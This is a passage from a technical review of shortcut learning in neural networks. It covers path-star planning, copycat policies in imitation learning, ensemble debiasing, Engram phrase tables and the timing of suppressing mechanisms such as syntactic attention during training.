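Huang and colleagues explain the effect mathematically for a simplified transformer with two attention layers and a graph with two arms of three nodes each. Suppose the arms are 5→3→1 and 5→8→9. The prompt lists the edges as pairs of tokens, followed by the goal and the start:

5 8, 3 1, 8 9, 5 3, then 1 5.

The model should output 3. In the solution the paper describes, the first layer attends from each position to the one before it, so it picks up the goal, 1, at the final 5 and 3 at the earlier 1 in the edge list. The second layer then matches the goal to that earlier 1 and reads the 3 stored there.

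The second output head makes the first layer easy to train because it takes its input directly from that layer, so its gradient doesn't pass through the untrained second layer. The head's target here is the goal, which is always just before the last token, so the first layer learns to attend to the previous position. The second layer can then learn to match the goal.

At the start of training, next-token prediction reduces the first layer's attention to the previous position, although the correct solution requires that attention. The second layer initially averages over all positions, so the model predicts better when the first layer attends to places in the edge list where the middle node might be. The middle node is never at the position just before the last token, so the gradient lowers attention to that position.

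Here, an easy target helps the model learn a harder skill. The same kind of previous-token head also supports induction, so suppressing it to prevent copying could damage this form of planning too. The proof by Huang and colleagues covers only two-token prediction on this tiny graph, with several parts of the model fixed and the two layers trained one after the other. However, they found very similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer trained on graphs with five arms.

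### Predicting the model's next internal state

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a target inside the network. A small extra network takes the transformer's final-layer vector at one position, together with the true next token, and predicts the vector at the next position. The loss is

next-token loss + λ₁ × (error in the predicted vector) + λ₂ × (difference between the token predictions from the predicted and actual vectors).

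The extra network can repeat this for several steps, and the transformer works without it after training. The prediction can succeed only if each vector contains the information that later predictions depend on. In a path-star graph, that includes which arm leads to the goal.

With the original 200,000 training graphs and 100 labels, the method solved nearly all test graphs in three sizes: two arms with ten nodes per path, five arms with five nodes per path, and seven arms with seven nodes per path. None of the other methods tested, including multi-token prediction, matched it on all three. Some of them had done better in earlier papers, but with fewer labels and a constant supply of new graphs.

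Teoh and colleagues suggest that predicting internal states avoids shortcuts better than predicting tokens. They also attribute their result to the richer training signal, and their experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The method clearly adds supervision about the goal, because they made the prediction reach far enough ahead to include it.

Their results on Countdown also show that the benefit depends heavily on the setup. Multi-token prediction raised accuracy from 33.1% to as much as 57.3%, a gain of 24 points, compared with less than 5 in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Next-latent prediction reached 58.7%, and 54.8% even when it predicted only one step ahead.

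The gains largely disappeared in ordinary language modelling. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Average accuracy on standard tests was 58.8% for next-token prediction, 58.7% for multi-token prediction and 59.2% for the best next-latent model. Perplexity on the same kind of text was slightly worse with the extra targets, rising from 10.52 to 10.83 or more. A training change that solves a planning puzzle may make little difference on text that mostly requires no such planning.

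### When the graph is in the model's parameters

In the experiments so far, every prompt contains a new graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2026), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues used one large graph throughout training and left its edges out of the prompt. Some training examples gave a node and asked for a neighbour, so the model stored the edges in its parameters. Others gave the end of an arm and asked for the path, but only for some of the arms, and the researchers tested the model on the remaining arms.

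Models trained with next-token prediction now succeeded on graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes. A model could find the correct first node with up to 100% accuracy on arms whose full paths were not in its training data. This worked even when the path examples trained the model to predict only the first node, a method that had failed completely when the graph was in the prompt.

The model seems to have found the first node without tracing the arm step by step. Nodes on the same arm ended up with similar embeddings, the vectors that represent them in the network, so the model could choose the neighbour of the start whose embedding was closest to the goal's. This replaces six to ten lookups with one comparison. When the researchers froze the embeddings, models could no longer learn to combine the lookups.

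The arrangement appeared even when the model trained only on single edges. This is surprising because a plain table of neighbours fits the same data and can be learned much sooner. On a tiny graph, a wide network could learn such a table in two steps of gradient descent, while the organised embeddings took about 100. An easy solution that fits the training data therefore does not always prevent a more useful one from developing. The paper leaves open why this happens in transformers.

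These results narrow the original claim considerably. Teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to plan, but the outcome also depends on where the graph is stored and on what else the model learns from the training data. Nagarajan is an author of both papers, and the newer one does not dispute the failure when the graph is in the prompt.

### The copycat problem

A similar shortcut appears in behavioural cloning, where researchers use recordings of an expert controlling a car or robot to train a policy, a network that chooses actions, to predict what the expert did in each situation. They often give the policy several recent observations, because a single camera image does not show how fast other cars are moving. But these observations also reveal the expert's last action. If the expert usually repeats the same action, the policy can predict well by copying it.

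Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and then drives for 30 seconds, with ten decisions a second. The recording contains 300 decisions to brake followed by 300 to accelerate. The table compares a policy that repeats the last action with one that reads the traffic light but makes random errors 2% of the time. The recorded score excludes the first decision because there is no earlier action to copy.

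| Policy | Correct on the recording | Correct in use after the light turns green |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last action | 598 of 599 (99.8%) | 0 of 300 |
| Read the light, with 2% errors | about 587 of 599 (98%) | about 294 of 300 |

When the expert switches to accelerating in the recording, the first policy can copy that new action from then on. In use, the policy's own last action was to brake, so it keeps braking. The earlier formula, 4λ(1 − λ) for a shortcut that is right a fraction λ of the time, also suggests that a policy trained only to repeat the last action would get about 1/150 of the usual signal for learning to read the light.

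This shortcut is harder to detect than the one in the path-star task, where a model's accuracy on new graphs is no better than chance. A copycat policy does well on new recordings, and the failure appears only when it is put in control.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, looked for the problem in six simulated robots. They showed the policies joint positions but not speeds, so a single observation left out important information. They measured how well another network could predict each action from the previous nine. For all six robots, the policy's actions were more predictable than the expert's, and for Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prediction error was about one-eighth as large. Policies tended to earn less reward the more predictable their actions were compared with the expert's.

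### Hiding the last action

It would be a mistake to remove all information about the last action, because the next one is usually almost the same. Wen and colleagues instead try to remove only what the last action adds once the next action is known. Their policy first turns the observations into an internal vector e. An adversary, which is a second network, tries to recover the last action, aₜ₋₁, from e and the correct next action, aₜ. The policy trains to minimise

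error in predicting aₜ from e − α × (adversary's error in predicting aₜ₋₁ from e and aₜ),

where α sets the strength of the adversary. Since the adversary already has aₜ, the policy gains nothing by removing information that the two actions share. The full method also adds noise and a penalty that limit how much information e can carry, known as an information bottleneck.

The table shows average reward in use. Higher is better, including for Reacher, where all the rewards are negative.

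| Robot | One observation | Two observations | Bottleneck only | Full method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,030 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 473 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 638 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −70 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 363 | 592 | 962 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,260 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

For every robot, the full method did better than ordinary training with two observations. The adversary helped a lot for Hopper, but for HalfCheetah the bottleneck alone did as well as the full method. The gain for Humanoid was small and left the policy far below the expert, so copying the last action was probably not the policy's main problem.

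The Hopper results also show that choosing a policy by its accuracy on recorded data can lead to picking the worse one. The ordinary policy's error in predicting the expert's next action was 0.00089, while a policy trained with the adversary but no bottleneck had an error of 0.00948, more than ten times as large. Yet the second policy earned a reward of 683, compared with 293 for the first.

### Predicting the change in action

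The adversary worked less well with camera images. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested it in the CARLA driving simulator with 100 hours of recorded driving. The squared change between one action and the next was below 0.001 in 68.8% of cases and at least 0.1 in only 9%, so repeating the previous action predicts the recorded actions very well.

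The researchers' own method gives the history to a separate network and trains it to predict the change in action, aₜ − aₜ₋₁. Repeating the last action amounts to predicting no change, which is wrong whenever the action should change. The policy receives the current image and an internal vector from the history network. Training the policy does not alter the history network, because the researchers block the gradient between them.

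The table shows the number of successful drives in dense traffic, averaged over three training runs. DAgger queries the expert for what to do in situations the policy itself has reached, and here it used 150,000 queries.

| Method | Training town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 13.1 | 2.0 |
| Image history | 34.1 | 15.3 |
| History with Wen and colleagues' adversary | 31.2 | 8.3 |
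| DAgger | 42.7 | 12.0 |
| Residual action prediction | 52.0 | 25.7 |

The policy performed worst when it saw only the current image. Wen and colleagues had noted earlier driving studies in which a single image worked best, but Chuang and colleagues withheld the car's speed, so their policy could learn about motion only from its history. Removing the whole history would have prevented copying, but it would also have removed information the policy needed to drive.

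Predicting the change in action may matter less than the method's name suggests. When the history network was trained to predict the last action instead, the information it was meant to exclude, the policy still completed 47.0 drives in the training town. That is nearly three-quarters of the full method's improvement over the ordinary history policy. Much of the benefit may therefore come from separating the two networks and blocking the gradient. Without the gradient block, the otherwise unchanged method completed 45.0 drives.

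Chuang and colleagues also tested copying directly. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy kept it moving, then replaced every earlier image with the current one so that the car appeared stationary. The ordinary policy switched to stopping in 40.9% of cases, compared with 16.2% for residual action prediction. Residual action prediction thus made the policy much less dependent on apparent motion but did not eliminate the dependence.

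### The same history with a different goal

Recordings of expert driving make poor tests of the copycat problem because the expert's future path usually follows from the recent past. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, therefore built a test from real journeys in the Waymo Open Dataset. They keep the first second of a journey and give the car a different destination, which they find by searching the connected lanes for places the car could reach by going straight, turning or changing lanes. A policy that only extends its recent path will reach some of these destinations but miss others.

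The test runs in a simulator that responds to the policy's actions, so errors affect what the policy sees next. As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues add reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards, to a network trained by imitation. The policy receives rewards for reaching the destination and making progress, and penalties for coming too close to other cars, leaving the road and changing speed or direction abruptly.

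They report that the combination is safer and more adaptable than imitation alone. As with the planning tasks, the improvement need not come from removing the shortcut, because the policy also learns from the rewards about destinations the expert never drove to. The penalty for abrupt changes even encourages the policy to keep doing what it was doing, which is often the right way to drive.

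## Giving the easy work to a separate component

The methods so far either hide a shortcut from the network or make it less rewarding. Another approach gives the easy work to a separate component, such as a second model or a lookup table, so the main network benefits less from learning it.

### Ensemble debiasing

Researchers were already using this idea in 2019 for language and vision tasks. In ensemble debiasing, a deliberately weak model first learns the shortcut. If the task is to answer questions about pictures, the weak model might receive only the question, which is often enough to guess that a banana is yellow. The main model then trains on the combined prediction of the two models. After training, the researchers discard the weak model.

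*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) tested several ways of combining the predictions. The shortcuts it studied were based on features that the task also needs, such as the wording of a question, so those features could not be removed from the input.

The simplest combination, a product of experts, multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales them. With two labels, this amounts to adding the models' outputs:

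p = 1 / (1 + e^(−y(b + h))),

where p is the probability of the correct label y, b is the weak model's output and h is the main model's.

Suppose again that the shortcut is right on a fraction λ of examples and that the weak model has learned it as well as possible. At the start of training, the main model's output h is close to zero, so the combined prediction has the same errors as a network that has learned only the shortcut. The examples where the shortcut is right push the main model towards it with a total strength of λ(1 − λ), and the exceptions push it away with a total strength of (1 − λ)λ, so the two cancel out. The training signal for the harder feature is reduced to 4λ(1 − λ) times its normal strength, as it is in the network that has learned only the shortcut.

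With λ = 0.9, the average signals are:

| Situation | Towards the harder feature | Towards the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, at the start | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary training, once the network has learned only the shortcut | 0.18 | 0 |
| Ensemble, at the start | 0.18 | 0 |
| Balanced data, at the start | 0.50 | 0 |

The ensemble therefore starts with the weak training signal that an ordinary network reaches only after learning the shortcut. There is little reason to expect it to learn the harder feature sooner, unless keeping the shortcut out of the main network frees capacity that the harder feature needs. The main network should instead be more robust, because discarding the weak model removes most of the reliance on the shortcut.

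Even this benefit is imperfect, because the weak model's output stays fixed and becomes too confident for the combination as the main model improves. Once the harder feature alone gives 88% confidence, the exceptions push the main model away from the shortcut with a strength of 0.055, while the other examples push it back with a strength of only 0.013. The main model can therefore learn to treat the shortcut as evidence against the answer it suggests, which would lower its accuracy on ordinary examples once the weak model is removed.

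Balancing the data so that the shortcut is right only half the time removes the benefit of learning it and keeps the full signal for the harder feature. At the start, the average gradient points in the same direction as the ensemble's but is 2.8 times as large. Training the ensemble with a larger step size could make up for this difference, but its signal would still depend heavily on rare exceptions.

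Balancing needs enough exceptions to work well. If 1,000 of 100,000 examples are exceptions, discarding examples until the groups match leaves only 2,000. Showing each exception 99 times keeps all the data but makes the network more likely to memorise those examples. A perfect shortcut has no exceptions, so neither method works.

### When the network does not learn the shortcut first

Balancing also requires researchers to know which examples are exceptions. Later methods were designed to find them automatically, on the assumption that a network learns the shortcut first. One well-known method, Just Train Twice, trains a network briefly and treats the examples that network gets wrong as likely exceptions. It then trains a second network with more weight on those examples.

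Qiu and colleagues tested this method and a similar one, Spare, on their artificial data. Both found the exceptions when the features were parities, because the network learned the much simpler shortcut early and separately from the other feature. With staircase features, the network learned parts of both features at the same time. Its early mistakes were a poor guide to the exceptions, since it could already get some exceptions right while still getting ordinary examples wrong.

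The Jaccard score measures how well the flagged examples match the true exceptions. It divides the number of examples in both sets by the number in at least one. If a method flags 1,500 examples and 700 of them are among 1,000 true exceptions, the score is 700/1,800, or 0.39. On the staircase data and a harder set of paired images, the best score was below 0.5. Giving the flagged examples more weight did not improve accuracy on the worst-performing group.

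Qiu and colleagues argue that these methods looked better than they were because the usual benchmarks have shortcuts much simpler than the intended feature. Almost all the methods also choose their settings using a balanced validation set, which still requires some knowledge of the shortcut.

Ensemble debiasing has a similar weakness if the weak model learns part of the harder feature. The combined prediction then already includes that part, so the main model gets a weaker training signal for learning it.

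### Engram, a lookup table for short phrases

In language models, the easy work is often useful, so the component that does it is worth keeping. For example, a model has to recognise "Princess of Wales" as a title before it can reason about the person. An ordinary transformer does this over several layers. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from earlier work in which a model's internal state at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" represents a country in layers 1 to 3, a title in layers 4 and 5, and the right person only in layer 6.

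Their method, Engram, gives the model a large table of learned vectors for short token sequences. At each position, it works as follows:

1. It merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitals or a leading space, which makes a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens 23% smaller.
2. It takes the last two and the last three tokens. At "Wales", these are "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales", if each word is one token.
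3. It applies eight hash functions to each sequence. A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns the sequence into a row number in a table. Different sequences can share a row, but they are unlikely to share all eight.
4. It joins the 16 retrieved vectors into one vector, e, and computes a key, k, and a value, v, from it.
5. It compares the key with the model's current internal vector, h, to decide how much of the value to use.

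The last step uses a gate between 0 and 1:

gate = σ(norm(h) · norm(k) / √d),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), norm rescales a vector to a standard size and d is its length. The model multiplies v by the gate, passes the result through a small filter that mixes nearby positions, and adds it to h. If the retrieved phrase doesn't fit the context, the gate can close. The table stores associations learned across the whole training set, so it cannot replace an induction head, which finds repetition in the current text.

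Unlike the weak model in ensemble debiasing, the table is trained with the main network and remains part of it afterwards. Larger models also use this design. For example, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram layers in blocks 2 and 15, according to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026).

### The comparison at equal size

Cheng, Tian and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small networks (experts) but uses only a few of them for each token. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. To make room for Engram's 5.7-billion-parameter table, the researchers reduced the number of selectable experts per layer from 72 to 55.

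| Test | Experts only | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 55.7 | 59.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
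| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 19.2 | 19.4 |

The gains from the phrase table were among the smallest on TriviaQA and PopQA, even though such a table might be expected to help most with facts. The researchers think that the early layers no longer have to recognise phrases, which leaves more layers for reasoning.

The Engram paper supports this with two measurements. When each layer's internal vector was passed through the model's output layer, the early layers' predictions were closer to the final ones with Engram than without it. And when the two models' internal vectors were compared at the ends of names, layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the ordinary model.

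These results fit the explanation, but they don't show that the spare layers improved reasoning. A table that supplies useful information about the next token would bring early predictions closer to the final ones even if the later layers did nothing new.

A comparison on long texts is more persuasive because it matches the two models by loss. The Engram model reached the ordinary model's final loss after about 46,000 steps instead of 50,000. Both models then had the same further training on long texts. The Engram checkpoint scored 97.0 on a test that requires finding several items hidden in a long text, compared with 84.2 for the ordinary model. On tracking the values of variables, it scored 87.2, compared with 77.0. The table therefore seems to have changed what the network could do, not only how well it predicted text overall.

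The trained network relied on the table much more for facts than for reading comprehension. When the table was switched off, scores on factual tests fell to between 29% and 44% of their original level, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81% to 93%. These figures overstate how much knowledge the table holds, because the network had never been trained to work without it. Still, they show that a developer could not simply discard the table after training, which is what happens to the separate component in ensemble debiasing.

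### Whether extra capacity explains the gains

Matching the total number of parameters rules out the simplest version of this objection. A table may still store phrases more efficiently than an expert does, in which case the gain would come from that efficiency and not from relieving the early layers. Cheng, Tian and colleagues found that the loss was lowest when the table held about 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any one token. Giving it much more raised the loss again, so the table could not replace most of the experts.

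*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) found less benefit in models of equal size. Moving a quarter of the parameters into a phrase table lowered the loss slightly, from 1.202 to 1.197, but did not clearly improve benchmark scores. BBH fell from 65.7 to 65.5 and MMLU from 68.3 to 67.7.

The table did help when the team added it without removing any experts. A table with 20 times as many entries as the model's vocabulary raised BBH from 53.4 to 57.1 and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 59.2 to 65.1. Extra capacity therefore explains a good part of the gain in these models. A table ten times larger lowered the loss further, but both scores were slightly lower than with the smaller table.

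The team's results on where to put the table are also evidence against the relief explanation. The average score across nine benchmarks was 45.4 without a table, 47.9 with one at layer 2 and 47.4 with one at layer 25. The table at layer 25 gave about four-fifths of the benefit, even though it supplies its information too late for most of the network to build on. In a smaller 12-layer model, Cheng, Tian and colleagues had found that layer 2 was best and that the benefit shrank with depth.

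Longer training may account for some of the disagreement. The Qwen Team trained on 300 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 69 in the main Engram comparison. With more training, an ordinary network might learn common phrases well enough without the table, so the table would mainly help early in training.

*Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Its table looks up patterns in the model's internal vectors instead of its tokens. The table raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average on four benchmarks by about 1.5 points after 35 billion training tokens, and by about 0.5 points after 140 billion.

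They also tested more directly whether a table can replace depth, by removing one of the model's 24 layers. The shorter model's average score was slightly higher than the ordinary model's, at 52.1 against 51.5. Extra capacity can't explain that result, because the shorter model had fewer parameters in total and used fewer per token. It scored lower on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and on MMLU, although the MMLU scores are weak evidence because all the models were close to the 25% expected from guessing.

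Smaller models give mixed results. In Cheng, Guan and colleagues' *Memory Grafting* (2026), a model with 0.92 billion parameters averaged 45.0 with Engram and 45.6 without it, while a model with 2.8 billion averaged 52.4 with it and 52.0 without. The smaller model's deficit came entirely from one test of yes-or-no questions, where its score fell by 9 points. On the other eight tests, it averaged about half a point higher with Engram. The researchers suggest that the smaller table caused more phrases to share rows.

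A network can also leave the table unused. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) added phrase tables to two models, and both learned to close the gates almost completely. After pretraining, the average gate was at most 0.0031 at every point where the table fed into the network. Deleting the tables from the released models changed their loss by less than 0.002.

Vollmer suggests that the first layers were already doing this work, since they contained filters that combine four neighbouring tokens. If so, an outside component has to be easier to learn from than what the network already has. But the Qwen models also use such filters in most layers and still benefited from an added table, so the filters can't be the whole explanation. Vollmer also blames noise from phrases sharing rows. The gates had an adjustable offset that made them easy to close, and a configuration error made the models train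 with a different optimiser from the one intended.

### Marking tokens instead of masking them

The separate component can be as small as a label on the input. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels. The paper starts from each token's two roles in training, as a target the model learns to predict and as context for predicting later tokens. Masking a token's loss removes only its role as a target.

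To separate the roles, the researchers replaced about 10% of the training tokens with wrong ones. Some replacements were random, and others were plausible words chosen by a small language model. In "The cat sat on the mat", a random replacement for "sat" might be "invoice" and a plausible one "slept". The wrong tokens appeared only as targets, only as context, or as both. The researchers measured the damage by how much each change raised the trained model's loss on clean text.

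Random and plausible wrong tokens did similar damage when they served as both targets and context. Random tokens did more damage when they were only targets, because they taught the model to predict nonsense, while plausible tokens did more when they were only context. This reversal held in three model families. In a further experiment, fitting the preceding text made a word more harmful as context only when the word did not fit the text that followed. Such a word seems plausible but gives the model misleading information about what comes next.

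The researchers then tried to repair the damage from plausible replacements, using the exact positions of the wrong tokens. They either masked the loss at those positions or kept the loss and added a learned marker to the input there. The marker lets the model identify unreliable tokens when it predicts later ones. During testing, they gave every token the marker for reliable text.

| Model | Damage recovered by masking | Damage recovered by marking |
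|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −13% | 39% |
| SmolLM2 | −0.3% | 41% |

Masking undid none of the damage and made GPT-2 slightly worse, perhaps partly because it also removed about a tenth of the training targets. It stopped the model from learning to predict the wrong tokens, but the model still learned to rely on them.

This does not count against HAPAX, which also masks the loss. Copying consists of predicting repeated tokens, so it makes sense to remove the loss on those predictions, and the tokens are genuine text that the model should still be able to read. Masking is a poor choice when the shortcut lies in how the model uses a token as context. In the copycat problem, for example, a policy reads the expert's last action to predict the next one, and it could do so just as easily if the loss on the last action were removed.

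Marking is also harder to apply to real text. Yuan and colleagues knew exactly which tokens were wrong because they had inserted them. A developer working with real text would first have to find the unreliable tokens, and plausible mistakes are the hardest to detect.

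## Deciding when to suppress a mechanism and when to stop

HAPAX suppresses copying throughout training, and the resulting model is bad at copying. A developer who wants both the harder skill and the easy mechanism could instead suppress the mechanism long enough for the harder skill to form, then stop. Whether this works depends heavily on when the suppression ends.

### Attention to grammatical neighbours

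The most detailed experiment concerns grammar. In "The bird builds ugly nests", "ugly" modifies "nests", which is the object of "builds". Trained language models often have separate attention heads for such relations, such as one that links adjectives to their nouns and another that links verbs to their objects. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) call this syntactic attention structure and study how it forms in BERT, a transformer that reads a passage with 15% of its tokens hidden and predicts the missing ones.

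To measure the structure, they picked the best attention head for each grammatical relation. They took the word with the highest attention weight to or from a given word as the model's prediction of its grammatical partner, and counted how often the prediction was right.

In ordinary training, this score rose sharply during a steep drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the model's grammar improved on BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it scores the acceptable sentence higher, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

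This order is what we would expect if grammar depends on syntactic attention, but timing is weak evidence. Among 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, those with clearer syntactic attention had neither a lower loss nor better grammar. The researchers therefore changed the structure during training by adding a term to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × Σ γ(i, j), over all pairs of grammatically linked words,

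where γ(i, j) is the highest attention weight that any head gives from word i to word j, plus the highest from j to i. An automatic parser supplied the links. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative λ promotes it. Because γ takes the strongest head for each pair, the model cannot avoid the penalty by moving a link to a different head.

### Brief and permanent suppression

When the researchers suppressed the structure from the start, the loss dropped sharply at around step 6,000, well before the normal transition. They attribute this to an alternative strategy that relies more on the wider context than on local grammar. The suppressed model's predictions improved first with long stretches of text and only later with a few words. Its attention also depended less on distance. It was ahead of the ordinary model for a while, but the ordinary model then overtook it.

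The table gives averages over three random seeds. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, and the researchers trained each model further on every task before testing it. The GLUE and grammar scores are percentages.

| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar | GLUE | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74 | 74 | 1.55 | 75 | 74 |
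| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75 | 74 | 1.55 | 76 | 75 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67 | 69 | 1.76 | 62 | 73 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74 | 59 | 2.17 | 77 | 63 |

Permanently suppressing syntactic attention lowered the model's grammar scores, which supports the view that such attention is a prerequisite for much grammatical ability. But the model still scored above chance, and by step 300,000 its GLUE score had almost caught up with the unsuppressed model's, so it must have developed other mechanisms that partly replaced syntactic attention. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) also found evidence of alternative mechanisms. Disrupting syntax heads in trained models affected grammatical predictions more than disrupting random heads did, but on only one of two measures. However, trained models may no longer need heads that helped them learn.

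Promoting the structure preserved grammar at a very high cost in general prediction.

Brief suppression helped only slightly. It lowered the loss by 0.02, so the model typically gave the correct token about 2% more probability, for example 0.204 instead of 0.200. The ordinary model's loss fell by 0.22 between steps 100,000 and 300,000. If it fell in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, the 0.02 gain was equivalent to roughly 10,000 steps of ordinary training. By step 300,000 the difference was no longer statistically significant, so there was no sign that brief suppression improved the final result.

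Even 0.02 may be an overestimate. The researchers chose 3,000 steps because that release time gave the lowest loss at step 100,000. Each average had a standard error of about 0.01, so if eight release times were equally good, the one with the lowest measured loss would look about 0.014 better than it was, on average, by chance. The significance test does not correct for this.

The paper's token counts are also too low by a factor of a thousand, almost certainly because "million" was written instead of "billion". The paper equates 100,000 steps with about 13 million tokens and 300,000 steps with 39 million, but each step used 256 sequences of 512 tokens, so 100,000 steps used 13.1 billion tokens.

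### Why the release time mattered

Brief suppression made the sudden rise in syntactic attention come earlier and reach a higher level. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suggest that the suppressed model learns associations between words faster, and that these associations later help it find grammatical links. They did not test this directly.

Longer suppression made the rise later and smaller, until there was no clear rise. The worst time to release the model was during the alternative transition, at around step 6,000. Models released then had a higher loss and lower scores on GLUE and grammar than models released before or well after it. The same pattern appeared when the researchers tested every model exactly 50,000 steps after its release, so differences in recovery time do not fully explain it.

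Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suggest that a network is unusually fragile in the middle of a transition, when a badly directed update can do lasting damage. If suppression stops before the transition, the model can still learn in the usual way. After the transition, the model already has a working strategy, and the change in the loss when suppression stops does little to disturb it.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, complicates this account because it rose steadily over the first 10,000 steps. It was at 30% of its peak when suppression ended at step 3,000 and at 60% when suppression ended at step 6,000, so the models differed in more than how far the alternative strategy had developed.

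Grammatically linked words are often next to each other, so the penalty may also have discouraged attention to nearby words in general. Early training might have benefited from attention spread more widely across the text rather than from less syntactic attention. A useful control would penalise attention between equally close words that have no grammatical link.

### Critical periods

The idea that timing can have permanent effects comes from biology, where a young animal deprived of normal sight during a critical period may never see properly. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) found a similar effect in image networks in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*. They trained a network on blurred photographs for a number of epochs (passes through the data), then on sharp ones for another 160. If the blur lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times the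 usual level. Forty epochs of blur did the most harm when they began at around epoch 30, and little or none when they came late.

The type of disruption also mattered. Turning the photographs upside down had no lasting effect, and replacing them with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues explain that noise gives the network no information about photographs, while a network trained on blurred photographs learns that photographs contain no fine detail. By the same reasoning, the risk in suppressing a mechanism for a long time comes from whatever the network learns in its place.

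Pawlak's replication, *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025), traces much of the damage to the learning rate schedule. The rate fell by 3% per epoch, so a network that had spent 60 epochs on degraded images started on clean ones at 16% of the original rate. Resetting the rate to its starting value almost eliminated the damage. The falling rate can't be the whole explanation, because Achille and colleagues also found critical periods with a constant learning rate. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) attributes these periods mainly to the depth of the network and the structure of the data.

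A shrinking learning rate probably doesn't explain why long suppression failed in BERT. The learning rate schedule spread the decline over a planned million steps, so the rate had barely fallen by step 50,000.

It is also doubtful that the BERT result shows a critical period. According to the paper's main text, the alternative transition ends a critical period. But according to one appendix, the term does not apply because the suppressed behaviour appears as soon as the penalty stops. That matches the results for brief suppression but not for long suppression. Another appendix adds that the effect does not last with further training.

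### Extra induction data at different times

Timing also matters when researchers strengthen a mechanism. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps. In each run, they quadrupled the loss on tokens that completed a repeated pair during one 500-step window. The runs used the same starting parameters and data order, so they differed only in when that window occurred.

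Without extra weight, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. When the extra weight was applied from step 4,000 to 4,500 or from 5,000 to 5,500, they formed as early as step 5,000. Applying it from step 2,000 to 2,500 changed the timing little. In the earliest windows, the same extra weight delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming.

The researchers could relate these results to a measurement from the ordinary run. They made many small random changes to the model's parameters and recorded how the losses on different tokens varied together:

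influence(i, j) = −covariance(lossᵢ, lossⱼ).

A negative influence between two tokens means that changes that improve the prediction of one tend to improve the prediction of the other. Among tokens in repeated pairs, the influence fell slowly for the first 2,000 steps and then quickly. Extra weight sped up learning only during the quick fall, when progress on one repeated pair also helped with others.

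An example can change from helpful to harmful during training. In a toy network that learned facts about living things, the example of a dog helped the network learn about sparrows while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but hindered it once it began to separate mammals from birds. Leaving out an example did the most damage at the stage when its influence was strongest.

Lee and colleagues used one run per window and measured only the induction heads, so they did not show whether earlier copying helps or harms any other skill. Their result does suggest that advice to intervene "early" is too vague, because a change made thousands of steps before a mechanism is ready to form can have the opposite effect to the same change made just before.

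### When the shortcut comes back

In the BERT experiment, the researchers wanted syntactic attention to return after they stopped suppressing it. If the suppressed mechanism is an unwanted shortcut, its return would defeat the purpose of suppressing it.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) analyses what happens after a misleading feature is removed once from a simple model. The removal raises the loss, which the model can lower again by rebuilding that feature or by relying more on the intended ones. If training continues to convergence, the model returns to its original reliance on the misleading feature. Stopping early can keep that reliance lower with only slightly higher loss, but only if the misleading feature is correlated with the intended ones.

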